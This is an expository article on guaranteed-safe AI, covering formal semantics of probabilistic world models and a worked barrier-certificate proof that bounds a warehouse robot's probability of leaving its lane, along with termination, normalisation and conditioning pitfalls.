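# What a safety proof needs from the formal semantics of a probabilistic world model

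## What a safety proof claims about a world model

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of research programmes that try to prove mathematically how likely an AI system is to cause harm, or at least to prove a numerical bound on that likelihood. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and defined it by three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable and how probable unacceptable outcomes may be. A verifier is a procedure that proves or bounds how far the AI system meets the specification in the world model. The resulting theorem is about the model, so it applies to a real road or warehouse only as far as the model describes them accurately.

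The case for this approach starts from the limits of testing: testers can find failures, but they cannot easily estimate how many they missed. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but that figure may no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. A world model at least makes such assumptions explicit, so people can dispute them.

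Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, had already argued for machine-checkable proofs that hardware and software comply with formal requirements, and that no other route guarantees control of very capable AI. The 2024 definition includes their proposal but requires less, since a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification also qualifies. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) takes the same approach to robots and vehicles. It proposes proving that the remaining risk is below a threshold and then continuing to lower the threshold, instead of waiting for a proof that covers every possible scenario. Such a claim has the form "P(harm) is at most ε", where ε is the limit someone has decided to accept.

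*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a programme on the subject until the end of 2027. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, gives as an example of a specification an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. It also promises a reference definition of the modelling languages with formal semantics, meaning a rule that fixes what each expression in a language stands for mathematically. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the output should be a single definition about as long as a dissertation.

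### The formal definition

An appendix to the 2024 paper states the idea in symbols. It starts from a set S of world states, a set A of actions and a set O of observations. Write Δ(X) for the probability distributions on a set X, 𝒫(X) for the subsets of X, and (O × A)* for finite histories of observations and actions. Write Π for the set of all policies and M for the set of all world models. Then:

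- A policy is a function π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A). It takes everything the system has seen and done so far and returns a distribution over its next action.
- A world model is a function m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)). It takes a state and an action and returns a set of distributions over the next observation and state. A set with one member is an ordinary probabilistic model; a larger set expresses uncertainty on which the modeller will not put a number.
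- A safety specification is a function ψ : Π × M → [0,1], which gives each pair of policy and world model a number.
- A verifier is an algorithm V : Π × M → 𝒫([0,1]) that computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and its answer may be a range of values.

The system counts as guaranteed safe when the verifier's answer lies in some permissible set.

Take a warehouse robot that should follow the centre of a lane. Let x(t) be its distance from the centre in metres after t steps, positive to one side and negative to the other. It starts at x(0) = 0 and moves according to

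x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + w(t),

where the disturbances w(t) are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.08. Harm means that |x(t)| reaches 1 at some step up to 100.

One way to fit this into the definition is to let the robot observe its position x exactly and let the policy be to correct by −0.2x at every step. The world model maps a position x and a correction u to the normal distribution with mean x + u and standard deviation 0.08, and ψ(π, m) is the probability of harm. The verifier succeeds if it returns a range inside [0, ε]. The policy matters a good deal because, without steering, the disturbances would accumulate to a standard deviation of 0.8 metres after 100 steps, and about one run in five would end with the robot a metre or more off centre.

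The definition requires only that S, A and O be sets. It specifies no sigma-algebra (the collection of sets that have probabilities) and doesn't require π, m or ψ to be measurable. This causes no problem when there are finitely many states, because every set of states can then have a probability. But the robot's position is a real number, so Δ(S) has no fixed meaning until someone chooses which sets of positions have probabilities. The type of ψ also doesn't tie its value to the probability of an event, since any function into [0,1] would qualify. These omissions seem reasonable in a position paper, but whoever writes the proof will have to fill them in.

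A footnote on verifiers that run forever and keep improving their estimates requires the set returned at an earlier time to lie inside the set returned later. If the set holds the values not yet ruled out, the later set should lie inside the earlier one, because a better estimate leaves fewer values.

### Why write the world model as a program

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Trained black-box simulators are near the bottom. Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law rank higher still. They see probabilistic programs as a promising format for reaching the higher levels. A probabilistic program can draw random values and weight its runs by how well they fit data. Engineers can write these programs by hand where the environment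 is known or controllable. In messier settings, language models can write them and human experts can audit the result. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty with machine-written models.

Staton, in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives much the same reasons. A world model should be interpretable and should be able to include physics and psychology side by side, and probabilistic programming languages are "one good candidate". The slides illustrate this with a fragment of Scenic, a language for describing traffic and robot scenarios, which Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, use to model a car that brakes for pedestrians (comments added):

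```
threshold = Range(4, 7)      # drawn once, when the behaviour starts
while True:                  # one pass per time step
    if self.distanceToClosest(Pedestrian) < threshold:   # too close
        strength = TruncatedNormal(0.8, 0.02, 0.5, 1)    # a new draw each time
        take SetBrakeAction(strength), SetThrottleAction(0)   # brake
    else:                    # road clear
        take SetThrottleAction(0.5), SetBrakeAction(0)
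```

Where the program makes each random draw affects what the model means. The program draws the distance at which the car reacts, between 4 and 7 metres, once per run, so the driver is cautious or careless throughout. The braking strength is about 0.8, where 1 is full braking, and varies a little from step to step. Moving the first line inside the loop would make the driver's caution change at every step, and would probably change the risk of collision. A person who knows driving but little measure theory can spot that difference and object to it, which is much of the appeal.

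The fragment is only part of a world model. Fremont and colleagues define the meaning of a Scenic program as a distribution over pairs of an initial scene and a rule that maps past scenes to the agents' next actions. Whichever simulator runs the scenario determines how a car moves when it brakes at 0.8. A proof that collisions are rare would therefore have to cover the simulator's physics as well as the Scenic program.

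Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry that no such model is accurate enough for a proof about it to be worth having. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, and the policy provably meets the specification in the model over n steps, then it should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)^n. With δ = 0.001 and the robot's 100 steps, this bound is about 0.905. It therefore allows a failure probability of about 0.095 from model error, far more than an ε of one in a million proved inside the model. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must live in a world that accurate models can describe. This may be true, but it only supports the existence of accurate models, and a proof that people can audit also needs the model to be readable.

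### Events, kernels and trajectories

The claim "P(harm) is at most ε" presupposes that harm is an event, a set of outcomes to which the model assigns a probability. An outcome is one complete way for things to turn out. Staton (2020), in *Probabilistic Programs as Measures*, uses a dartboard to explain why probabilities are assigned to sets of outcomes. The chance of hitting any exact point is zero, yet every dart that lands hits some point. Regions can have positive probability, and the chance of scoring 20 is the sum of the chances of hitting the three regions that score 20. Similarly, the robot's position after one step equals exactly 0.05 with probability zero, but it is at least 0.08 metres from the centre with probability about 0.32.

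The sigma-algebra of a model is the collection of all its events. It contains the empty set and is closed under complement and countable union. Suppose someone rolls a die and tells an observer only whether the number is odd or even. The observer's sigma-algebra has four members: the empty set, {1, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and the set of all six numbers. The set {6} is not among them, so its probability in this model is undefined, not zero. For real numbers, the usual choice is the Borel sets, the smallest sigma-algebra that contains the intervals.

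Not every set of real numbers can be an event if every event must have a length. Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen (2020) recall Vitali's 1905 proof in *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming*. Vitali split the interval from 0 to 1 into countably infinitely many disjoint pieces, each a shifted copy of the others (with anything pushed past 1 wrapping round to 0). Shifting a set should not change its length, so all the pieces would have the same length. Their total length would then be zero if that length were zero and infinite if it were positive, but the total should be 1, so these pieces cannot have a length.

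A function is measurable if, for every event in its output space, the set of inputs mapped into that event is also an event. For example, the function |x| maps an input into the event "at least 1" when x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1. The set of these inputs is a union of two intervals, so it is an event.

A kernel describes one random step by giving a probability distribution over next states for each current state. For the robot, k(x, U) is the probability that the next position falls in the set U when the present position is x. For k to be a kernel, k(x, ·) must be a probability distribution for every x, and k(·, U) must be a measurable function for every event U. From x = 0.9, the next position is normal with mean 0.72 and standard deviation 0.08. Reaching 1 takes a disturbance of 3.5 standard deviations, which has probability about 0.00023. From the centre, it would take 12.5.

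The condition on k(·, U) looks like a technicality, but chaining steps together depends on it. The probability that the robot is in U after two steps is an average, over all the places y where it might be after one step:

P(x(2) ∈ U) = ∫ k(y, U) k(0, dy).

The integral is well defined because k(y, U) is measurable in y. Here it gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation about 0.102.

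A trajectory is the whole sequence of states in one run. For the robot, it is a list of 101 numbers, x(0) to x(100), which might begin 0, 0.06, −0.03. The harm event is the set of trajectories in which |x(t)| ≥ 1 for at least one t up to 100, so it includes a run that reaches 1.02 metres at step 40 and then returns to the centre.

### What the program means

The robot's model fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

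```
x = 0; harm = false
repeat 100 times:
    w = sample(normal(0, 0.08))
    x = 0.8 * x + w
    if abs(x) >= 1: harm = true
return harm
```

This program only draws. Many world models must also learn from data, and for that a program scores its runs, which means that it multiplies each run's weight by a number saying how well the run fits an observation. Staton's 2020 chapter has a small example. Buses come at ten an hour on weekdays and three an hour at weekends. Someone who has forgotten the day counts four buses in an hour. The program draws "weekend" with probability 2/7, then scores the run by the probability of seeing four buses: 0.168 at a weekend and 0.019 on a weekday. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.048 for the weekend and 0.014 for a weekday. The total, about 0.062, is the normalising constant, and dividing by it puts the probability of a weekend at about 0.78.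 (The chapter prints the final two figures the other way round.)

There are two standard ways to define what a program means. An operational semantics describes how it runs, step by step. A denotational semantics assigns it a mathematical object, which for a probabilistic program is a measure (a rule that gives each event a size) or a kernel. Dahlqvist and colleagues compare the two on a loop that tosses a fair coin until it shows 1. Operationally, the loop stops after exactly n tosses with probability 1/2^n, and after two tosses on average. Denotationally, the loop is the distribution that puts probability 1 on the result 1, since an endless run of zeros is possible but has probability zero.

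Safety proofs mostly use denotational semantics, because it lets the prover replace code with mathematics piece by piece. In Staton's semantics, a draw denotes the distribution it draws from, and running one piece of code after another denotes integration, as in the two-step formula above. The body of the robot's loop, without the harm flag, denotes the kernel k. The whole program denotes a distribution on true and false, and the weight on "true" is P(harm), which the proof has to bound.

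A computer, however, executes the operational semantics, usually with pseudo-random numbers in place of true randomness. An adequacy theorem states that a program's running behaviour matches its denotational semantics. Staton, Yang and colleagues (2016) proved one in *Semantics for probabilistic programming* for an idealised language with continuous distributions and scoring.

### What the proof relies on

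A proof that P(harm) is at most ε, for the robot or for anything larger, relies on four things:

1. The program defines probabilities, which means that the total weight of its runs is finite and greater than zero.
2. Harm is an event, so that the set of harmful trajectories has a probability for the proof to bound.
3. The parts compose, so that what someone has proved about one step, or about one component such as a sensor, still holds and still helps inside the whole model.
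4. The simulator agrees with the mathematics, so that the code people run and test produces outcomes with the probabilities in the proof, up to an error with a known bound.

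## A safety proof worked through line by line

The warehouse robot, with its rule of motion x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + w(t), is simple enough for a complete proof. The proof below shows that harm, a distance of 1 metre or more from the centre of the lane within 100 steps, has probability at most 2.1 in a million. It relies on a certificate, a mathematical object whose checkable properties imply the claimed bound. Here the certificate is a function of the robot's position:

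B(x) = exp(15.625 x²).

B is 1 at the centre of the lane and about 6.1 million at a distance of 1 metre. One step raises its expected value by at most 0.118, wherever the robot is. After 100 steps the expected value is therefore at most about 12.8, and a positive quantity that averages 12.8 very rarely reaches 6.1 million. In five lines:

1. For every position x, E[B(next) | x] = 1.118 B(x)^0.8.
2. For every position x, 1.118 B(x)^0.8 ≤ B(x) + 0.118.
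3. Let M(t) = B(x(t)) + 0.118 (100 − t). Given everything up to step t, the expected value of M(t+1) is at most M(t).
4. If the robot is 1 metre or more from the centre at step t, then M(t) ≥ exp(15.625).
5. Therefore P(harm) ≤ M(0) / exp(15.625) = 12.8 / 6,107,000, or about 2.1 in a million.

Most of the lines depend on some fact about what the program means, and a change to the program could make that fact false.

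### One step of the robot

Line 1 averages B over the disturbance. If w is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², and 2sσ² is less than 1, then

E[exp(s(m + w)²)] = (1 − 2sσ²)^(−1/2) exp(s m² / (1 − 2sσ²)).

For the robot, s = 15.625 and σ² = 0.0064, so 2sσ² = 0.2 and the factor in front is 1/√0.8, or 1.118. Since m = 0.8x, the exponent is 15.625 × 0.64x² / 0.8, which is 0.8 times the exponent in B(x). That gives 1.118 B(x)^0.8.

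This step depends on a semantic fact, that the integral exists and is finite. If s were 78.125 or more, the integral would be infinite, because B would grow at least as fast as the normal density shrinks. Steinhardt and Tedrake's *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* uses certificates of this shape for systems with many dimensions and points out that cubic or higher terms in the exponent would also make the expected value infinite. Finiteness also depends on the program. If the program used a Laplace distribution instead of a normal one, the heavier tails would make the integral infinite for every positive s, and this proof would fail at its first line.

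The step must also be a kernel, so that the next step can average the result of line 1 over x. A kernel makes the probability of each event measurable in x, and therefore also the expected value of any non-negative measurable function, such as B. The robot's update is a kernel because 0.8x + w is continuous in both x and w.

Line 2 is ordinary algebra. B is never below 1, and the difference 1.118 b^0.8 − b falls as b rises above 1, so it is at most 0.118, its value at b = 1. At the centre of the lane, the disturbance can only push the robot outwards, so the expected value of B rises from 1 to 1.118. Half a metre out, steering outweighs the disturbance, and the expected value falls from about 50 to about 25.

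### A hundred steps

A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given its whole past, is never more than its present value. B(x(t)) is not a supermartingale, because its expected value rises near the centre. M(t) includes a term that falls by 0.118 at every step, which cancels the largest possible rise in expected value and makes M(t) a supermartingale. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) describes this kind of time-dependent term as the standard device in such proofs.

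The phrase "given everything up to step t" only makes sense if there is one distribution over whole trajectories. A separate distribution for each of the 100 positions would not be enough, because P(harm) also depends on whether the bad steps fall in the same few runs or in different ones. Line 3 therefore relies on the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which says that, given a starting state and a kernel for each step, exactly one distribution over infinite trajectories agrees with those kernels on every finite stretch. The proof first assigns probabilities to events that concern finitely many steps and then extends them to all other events. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) presents a version checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The theorem puts no restriction on the state spaces, so a prover who has shown that each step is a kernel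 doesn't need a separate proof that the distribution over trajectories exists. For 100 steps the finite case is enough, but a claim about harm at any time in the future would need the full theorem.

The model is a program, but line 3 is about a sequence of random steps. A semantic rule connects them: running one piece of code after another means composing their kernels, as in the robot's two-step formula. *Guarded Kleene Algebra with Tests* (2019) gives this as the usual reading of probabilistic programs. So the loop denotes the robot's kernel composed with itself 100 times, and the one-step inequality applies on every pass. Composition is also associative, as Degenne (2025) records in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, so a prover can analyse the first 60 steps and the last 40 separately and then join the results.

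A small edit to the code shows why this rule matters. Suppose someone moves the line that draws w above the loop, so that the same disturbance acts on the robot at every step. The robot's position then approaches 5w, and it leaves the lane whenever w is more than 0.2 metres (2.5 standard deviations) in either direction. P(harm) is now about 1.2 in 100. Both versions contain the same lines and draw w from the same distribution, but only the original draws it independently at each of the 100 steps.

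### From the certificate to the probability of harm

Line 4 holds because B is at least exp(15.625) at any distance of 1 metre or more, and the time term is never negative up to step 100. The line also requires harm to be an event. Harm is an event here because it is a union of 100 events of the form "|x(t)| ≥ 1", though this can be harder to show in richer models. The program returns "true" on exactly the runs in which harm occurs, since nothing in it resets the harm flag.

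Line 5 is Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939. Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy (2025), in *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds*, state that if M is a non-negative supermartingale and C is a positive threshold, the probability that M ever reaches C is at most E[M(0)]/C. To prove this, we stop each run when M first reaches C, or at step 100 if it never does. The expected value of M at the stopping point is at most E[M(0)]. The runs that reached C contribute at least C times their probability to that expected value, and the other runs contribute zero or more. So C times the probability of reaching C is at most E[M(0)].

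The robot starts at the centre, so M(0) = 1 + 100 × 0.118 = 12.8. (The exact rise is 0.11803, so a formal proof would round it up to 0.1181. The result is still below 2.1 in a million.)

Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018) state the last three lines as a general theorem in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. Suppose a non-negative function is at most γ on the starting states and at least 1 on the harmful ones, and its expected value rises by at most c per step. Then the probability of harm within T steps is at most γ + cT. Dividing B by exp(15.625) puts the robot's proof in this form, with γ about 1.6 in 10 million and c about 1.9 in 100 million.

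The formula makes it easy to see how the bound responds to changes:

- For a robot that may start anywhere within half a metre of the centre, the bound is about 10 in a million.
- For 1,000 steps it is about 19 in a million.
- After about 52 million steps it exceeds 1 and is worthless.

The last of these is due partly to the robot itself. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, note that under additive normal disturbances a system like this one has zero probability of staying in its safe region forever. A safety claim about such a robot therefore has to include a time limit.

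### How loose the bound is

The robot's update is linear and its disturbances are normal, so x(t) is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 0.0064 (1 − 0.64^t) / 0.36. Its standard deviation rises towards 0.133 metres but stays below it, so the edge of the lane is always at least 7.5 standard deviations from the mean. The probability of being outside the lane at any given step is therefore at most 6.4 in 10^14. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of being outside the lane at one or more of the 100 steps is at most about 6 in 10^12.

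The certificate is therefore sound, but its bound is about 330,000 times as large as one from a direct calculation. Line 2 allows the expected value of B to rise by 0.118 at every step and so reach 12.8, when in fact it never exceeds 1.5. This makes the bound only about eight times larger, and the exponent matters far more. The proof uses 15.625 only to keep the arithmetic tidy. With 25 instead, the largest rise per step is 0.59 and the bound is (1 + 59) / exp(25), or about 8 in 10 billion.

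A bad choice of certificate can make the bound useless. The simplest possible certificate, for example, is 1 outside the lane and 0 inside it. From just inside the edge, the robot leaves at the next step with probability 0.0062, and the theorem adds up this worst case over all 100 steps to give a bound of 0.62. Laurenti and Lahijanian identify this worst-case allowance as a main source of looseness in certificates generally. They also show that an alternative method, which divides the state space into finitely many cells, converges to the true probability as the cells shrink. Certificates have no such guarantee, but they require less computation.

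How much the looseness of the bound matters depends on the limit ε. Steinhardt and Tedrake certified that a simulated pendulum would stay near upright for an hour with a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, though they estimated the true probability at about 1 in 10^10. They consider this good enough in practice, because most roboticists want to know where a controller succeeds 99% of the time, and the certified region was not much smaller than the real one. That seems right for a pendulum, but the certificate would not satisfy a regulator who required a failure probability below one in a billion.

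### Why people use certificates anyway

The direct calculation works only because every x(t) is normally distributed. If the robot's motors could not correct by more than 0.15 metres in one step, the distribution of x(t) would have no simple formula. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) notes that the safety probability of nonlinear systems has no closed form even when the noise is additive.

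The certificate, however, is still valid after the change. Up to 0.75 metres from the centre, the steering is the same as before. Between 0.75 metres and the edge of the lane, the expected next value of B is less than a quarter of its present value, so the inequality still holds and P(harm) is still at most 2.1 in a million. Beyond about 1.4 metres, the weakened steering is too weak for the inequality to hold. This doesn't affect the bound, because Steinhardt and Tedrake's version of the theorem freezes each run when it leaves the safe region and so requires the inequality only inside it.

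Certificates are attractive mainly because they replace a question about the distribution after 100 steps with a question about one step, asked at every position. The hard part is finding B. Harold Kushner, a control theorist, derived bounds of this kind in the 1960s but gave no general procedure for finding good functions. In 2004, Stephen Prajna and colleagues published the first such algorithm that Steinhardt and Tedrake know of. It required B to be a true supermartingale, which generally doesn't exist if the noise persists at the target, as it does at the centre of the robot's lane. Steinhardt and Tedrake combined Kushner's allowance for a small rise in B's expected value with a computer search over exponentials of quadratics.

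Steinhardt and Tedrake's search uses sums of squares, as later tools do. Checking that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but any polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares is never negative, and standard optimisation software can look for such a sum efficiently. In a heating model of a seven-room building, one such check took about 17 seconds. An earlier method that divided the state space into cells needed 11 hours for five rooms, although Steinhardt and Tedrake simplified the dynamics somewhat.

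In *StochasticBarrier.jl*, Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) present a software package that searches automatically for certificates, both sums of squares and functions that are constant on each cell of a grid. They tested it on more than 30 cases with between one and six dimensions, far fewer dimensions than a model of a busy road would need. Other researchers use a neural network as B. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains networks whose properties imply that, with at least a stated probability, a system reaches its goal before it reaches an unsafe state. ARIA's call for proposals of April 2024 lists a related certificate, the reach-avoid supermartingale, among those that its modelling language could check.

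### How the proof compares with testing

Suppose engineers run the robot n times, for 100 steps each, and see no harm. If the probability of harm per run were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n, which equals 0.05 when n is about 3/p. For p = 2.1 in a million, n is about 1.4 million. After that many harmless runs, the engineers can state with 95% confidence that P(harm) is at most 2.1 in a million, the same figure the certificate gives. To match the direct calculation's 6 in 10^12, they would need about 470 billion harmless runs.

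The same arithmetic qualifies what Dalrymple and colleagues infer from a self-driving car that drives a million miles without a failure. A car that fails on average once every million miles would still have a 37% chance of such a record. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million miles, the car would need to drive about three million miles without a failure.

The two kinds of evidence concern different things. If the engineers test the physical robot in its warehouse, the result is about that robot, and they need no model of its wheels or floor. The runs must be independent, though, and the conditions must stay the same. The test also carries a 5% allowance for luck, since a robot with a harm probability of exactly 2.1 in a million would pass one time in 20. The proof has no such allowance and holds for every run of the mathematical robot, but it doesn't cover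 the physical one. If the engineers test in a simulator instead, they get a statistical result about the simulator, which seems to be the weakest of the three.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Standardised tests are at level 2, a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9, and a bound whose proof is short enough for people to read and check at level 10. The robot's proof would be at level 10. But the scale ranks only the verifier, and a level 10 proof about a poor world model could easily be less informative than a few thousand runs on the real floor.

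Real runs can also test the model that the proof relies on. Each run provides 100 observations of x(t+1) − 0.8 x(t), which under the model are independent normal draws with standard deviation 0.08. Testing that assumption directly takes far fewer runs than waiting for a robot to leave its lane, at least for the ordinary disturbances that make up most of the data. The test is much less useful for rare, large disturbances.

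### What the proof leaves open

The five lines don't establish whether the model is true. If the real disturbances had a standard deviation of 0.12 metres instead of 0.08, the probability of harm would be roughly 5 in 100,000, more than 20 times the proven bound. Leaving out rare events can cause a larger error. If a passing forklift knocked the robot a metre or more off course once in a million steps on average, that alone would add about 10 in 100,000 to the risk over 100 steps. A normal distribution fitted to ordinary days would give such a knock a probability of practically zero, and the proof would not change.

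The proof also doesn't show that the simulator implements this model exactly. The simulator uses pseudo-random draws and rounds its numbers, and the engineers may have given it a different time step or a steering limit that the mathematical model lacks. Some such differences leave the bound intact, as the capped motors showed, but someone has to check them against the one-step inequality.

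## Checking that the program defines a probability distribution

The warehouse robot's program only draws random values, and its loop makes exactly 100 passes, so the weights of its runs add up to 1 and it needs no separate check that it defines a probability distribution. A richer world model may score its runs against data, contain a loop with no fixed limit, or condition on the exact value of a continuous quantity. Any of these can leave it without a probability distribution. A compiler will usually still accept the program, because type-checking only confirms that each expression has the right kind of value.

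### Total weight

Here is a three-line program that type-checks and defines no probabilities:

```
x = sample(exponential(1))
score(exp(x))
return x
```

The exponential distribution with rate 1 has density e^(−x) for x ≥ 0, and the score multiplies each run's weight by e^x. The total weight is the integral of e^(−x) e^x = 1 over all positive x, which is infinite. Every run has a finite weight, and Staton's semantics still gives the program a meaning, in which the weight of an interval is its length. But dividing these weights by an infinite total doesn't give a probability distribution. If the second line is score(exp(x/2)) instead, the total is the integral of e^(−x/2), which is 2, and dividing by 2 gives an exponential distribution with mean 2.

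Suppose harm means that x exceeds 10. In the repaired program, the probability of harm is e^(−5), or about 0.0067. In the original, it is undefined, because it is infinity divided by infinity. A tool that cut x off at 20 without warning would report 0.5, and one that cut it off at 1,000 would report 0.99. An engineer who ran the program could also miss the fault. The average weight is typically about 9 over a thousand runs and about 16 over a million, and neither figure looks odd on its own.

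The same thing can happen in a model with no exponentials in sight. Suppose a program learns the size of the robot's disturbances from a single reading w. It draws a standard deviation σ uniformly between 0 and 1 and scores the run by the normal density of w. For w = 0.08 the total weight is about 1.03. For w = 0 the score is 0.4/σ, and its integral from 0 to 1 is infinite. A sensor that rounds to the nearest millimetre would report exactly 0 about once in 200 steps. (A second reading that isn't 0 makes the total finite again.)

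If a program scores n times and no score exceeds K, the total weight is at most K^n and therefore finite. The total must also be greater than zero, which fails if the data give every run weight zero, as when a log records a move to which the model assigns probability zero.

P(harm) is the weight of the harmful runs divided by the total weight, so a safety proof needs a lower bound on the total weight as well as an upper bound on the harmful weight. If the harmful runs weigh at most 2.1 in a million and the total weight is 0.062, as in the example of the forgotten weekday, then P(harm) is at most about 34 in a million. To get a lower bound on the total weight, a prover can find a set of runs that has probability at least a and in which every run has a score of at least c. The total weight is then at least a × c.

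### Loops that may never finish

A program that only draws can lose weight too, if some of its runs never end. Suppose the robot must clear its queue of jobs before it drives down the lane:

```
jobs = 1
while jobs > 0:
    if flip(0.50025): jobs = jobs + 1    # a new job arrives
    else: jobs = jobs - 1                # the robot finishes one
```

If arrivals have probability p ≥ 0.5, the queue eventually empties with probability (1 − p)/p. For p = 0.5 that is 1, although the average number of turns is infinite. For p = 0.50025 it is 0.999, so one run in a thousand goes on forever. The two versions are hard to tell apart by testing. After a million turns, about 8 runs in 10,000 are still going for p = 0.5, and about 14 in 10,000 for p = 0.50025.

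The whole program now gives "true" and "false" a combined weight of 0.999, and the prover needs a rule for the missing 0.001. The certificate for the lane still shows that at most 2.1 runs in a million end in harm.

| Treatment of endless runs | Bound on P(harm) | What the bound means |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 2.1 in a million | probability that the run ends and harm occurred |
| Divide by 0.999 | 2.1 in a million | probability of harm, given that the run ends |
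| Count them as harm | about 1,002 in a million | probability of harm, whatever the endless runs do |

The first two rows differ only in the fourth digit here, but the gap grows as more probability is missing. If the queue emptied in only one run in a hundred, dividing by that probability would multiply the figure by 100. Ignoring the endless runs is worse, because a program that never halts would then count as perfectly safe.

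This convention is common in program logics. *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends a logic called Eris, in which a proof uses a budget ε of "error credits" to exclude unlikely outcomes. By the theorem behind Eris, the program halts with a bad value with probability at most ε, but this implies nothing about whether it halts. To show that a sampler returns a value t with probability exactly μ(t), a prover needs an upper bound on the probability of returning t, another on the probability of returning anything else, and a separate proof that the sampler halts with probability 1.

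Counting endless runs as harm is the only sound treatment without further knowledge, but it can be far too pessimistic. For example, a robot that clears its queue forever never enters the lane. If harm is a property of the trajectory and not of the returned value, the prover can bound the probability of harm within the first 100 steps, even for endless runs. This seems better for most world models, because a safety claim usually needs a time limit.

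### What no algorithm can decide

Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, prove that no tool can determine for every program whether it halts with probability 1, and they classify how undecidable the problem is. Their results hold even for simple programs with rational numbers, while-loops and coin tosses with rational probabilities, but no continuous draws or scoring.

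They classify questions by the quantifiers needed to state them. A question is in the class Σ⁰₁ if it has the form "is there a y such that R(y)?", where a computer can check R. The question whether an ordinary program halts has this form, with y as the number of steps. Σ⁰₂ questions have the form "is there an x such that, for every y, R(x, y)?", and Π⁰₂ questions "for every x, is there a y such that R(x, y)?" Π⁰₃ adds another alternation. A question is complete for its class if every other question in the class reduces to it. Kaminski and Katoen's results are as follows, with q a rational number:

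| Question | Complete for |
|---|---|
| Does the program halt with probability 1 on this input? | Π⁰₂ |
| Does it halt with probability 1 on every input? | Π⁰₂ |
| Is its expected running time finite on this input? | Σ⁰₂ |
| Is its expected running time finite on every input? | Π⁰₃ |
| Is the expected value of a variable greater than q? | Σ⁰₁ |
| Is it less than q? | Σ⁰₂ |
| Is it equal to q? | Π⁰₂ |

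The first row reflects the form of the question, which is whether for every margin δ > 0 there is a number of steps k within which the program halts with probability more than 1 − δ. For given δ and k, a computer can check this by trying every possible sequence of coin tosses in the first k steps.

The two rows on bounds matter most for safety. Take a variable that is 1 if the program ends in harm and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability of ending in harm. A computer can confirm any true lower bound q by adding up the probabilities of harmful runs until the total exceeds q. Confirming an upper bound q is harder, because it requires a number below q that the probability of harm within k steps never exceeds, for any k. A certificate like the robot's can prove this for every k at once. But no format of machine-checkable certificate can cover every true upper bound, because a computer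 could then confirm them all by searching through the certificates, which Σ⁰₂-completeness rules out. For the same reason, no proof format covers every program that halts with probability 1.

These results are about all programs at once, so they don't prevent a proof for a particular program. If a language allows only loops with a fixed number of passes, as the robot's does, every program in it terminates. A loop also terminates with probability 1 if every pass finishes and has at least some fixed positive chance p of being the last, and it makes at most 1/p passes on average. Termination also helps with the upper bounds. If a program halts with probability 1, "harm has probability less than ε" is equivalent to "the program halts without harm with probability greater than 1 − ε", and a computer given enough time can confirm every true claim of the second kind.

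Kaminski and Katoen later wrote a journal paper with Matheja, *On the Hardness of Analyzing Probabilistic Programs*. According to RWTH Aachen, it also covers questions such as whether the covariance of two variables equals a constant.

### Exact readings of continuous quantities

Conditioning on an event means dividing by its probability, but an exact reading of a continuous quantity has probability zero. The semantics must therefore define conditioning another way, and the choice of definition can change the answer. Let x and y be independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose a program conditions on their being equal. If it observes that x − y is 0, the probability that x is more than 1 away from 0 is about 0.16. If it observes that x/y is 1, the probability is about 0.37, because a narrow band around the ratio 1 is wider where y is large. The semantics must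 therefore specify which quantity the program observes. It must also specify which answer holds at a single point, because probability theory determines conditional probabilities only up to sets of probability zero. The usual solution is to score observations by a density, relative to ordinary length on the real line, and to take the continuous version of the answer where one exists.

Even when a conditional distribution has a canonical version, there may be no way to compute it. In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) construct two random variables, each of which a computer can sample to any accuracy. No program computes the conditional distribution of one given the other, even if the program is allowed to fail on a set of readings of probability zero. This conditional distribution is continuous outside such a set.

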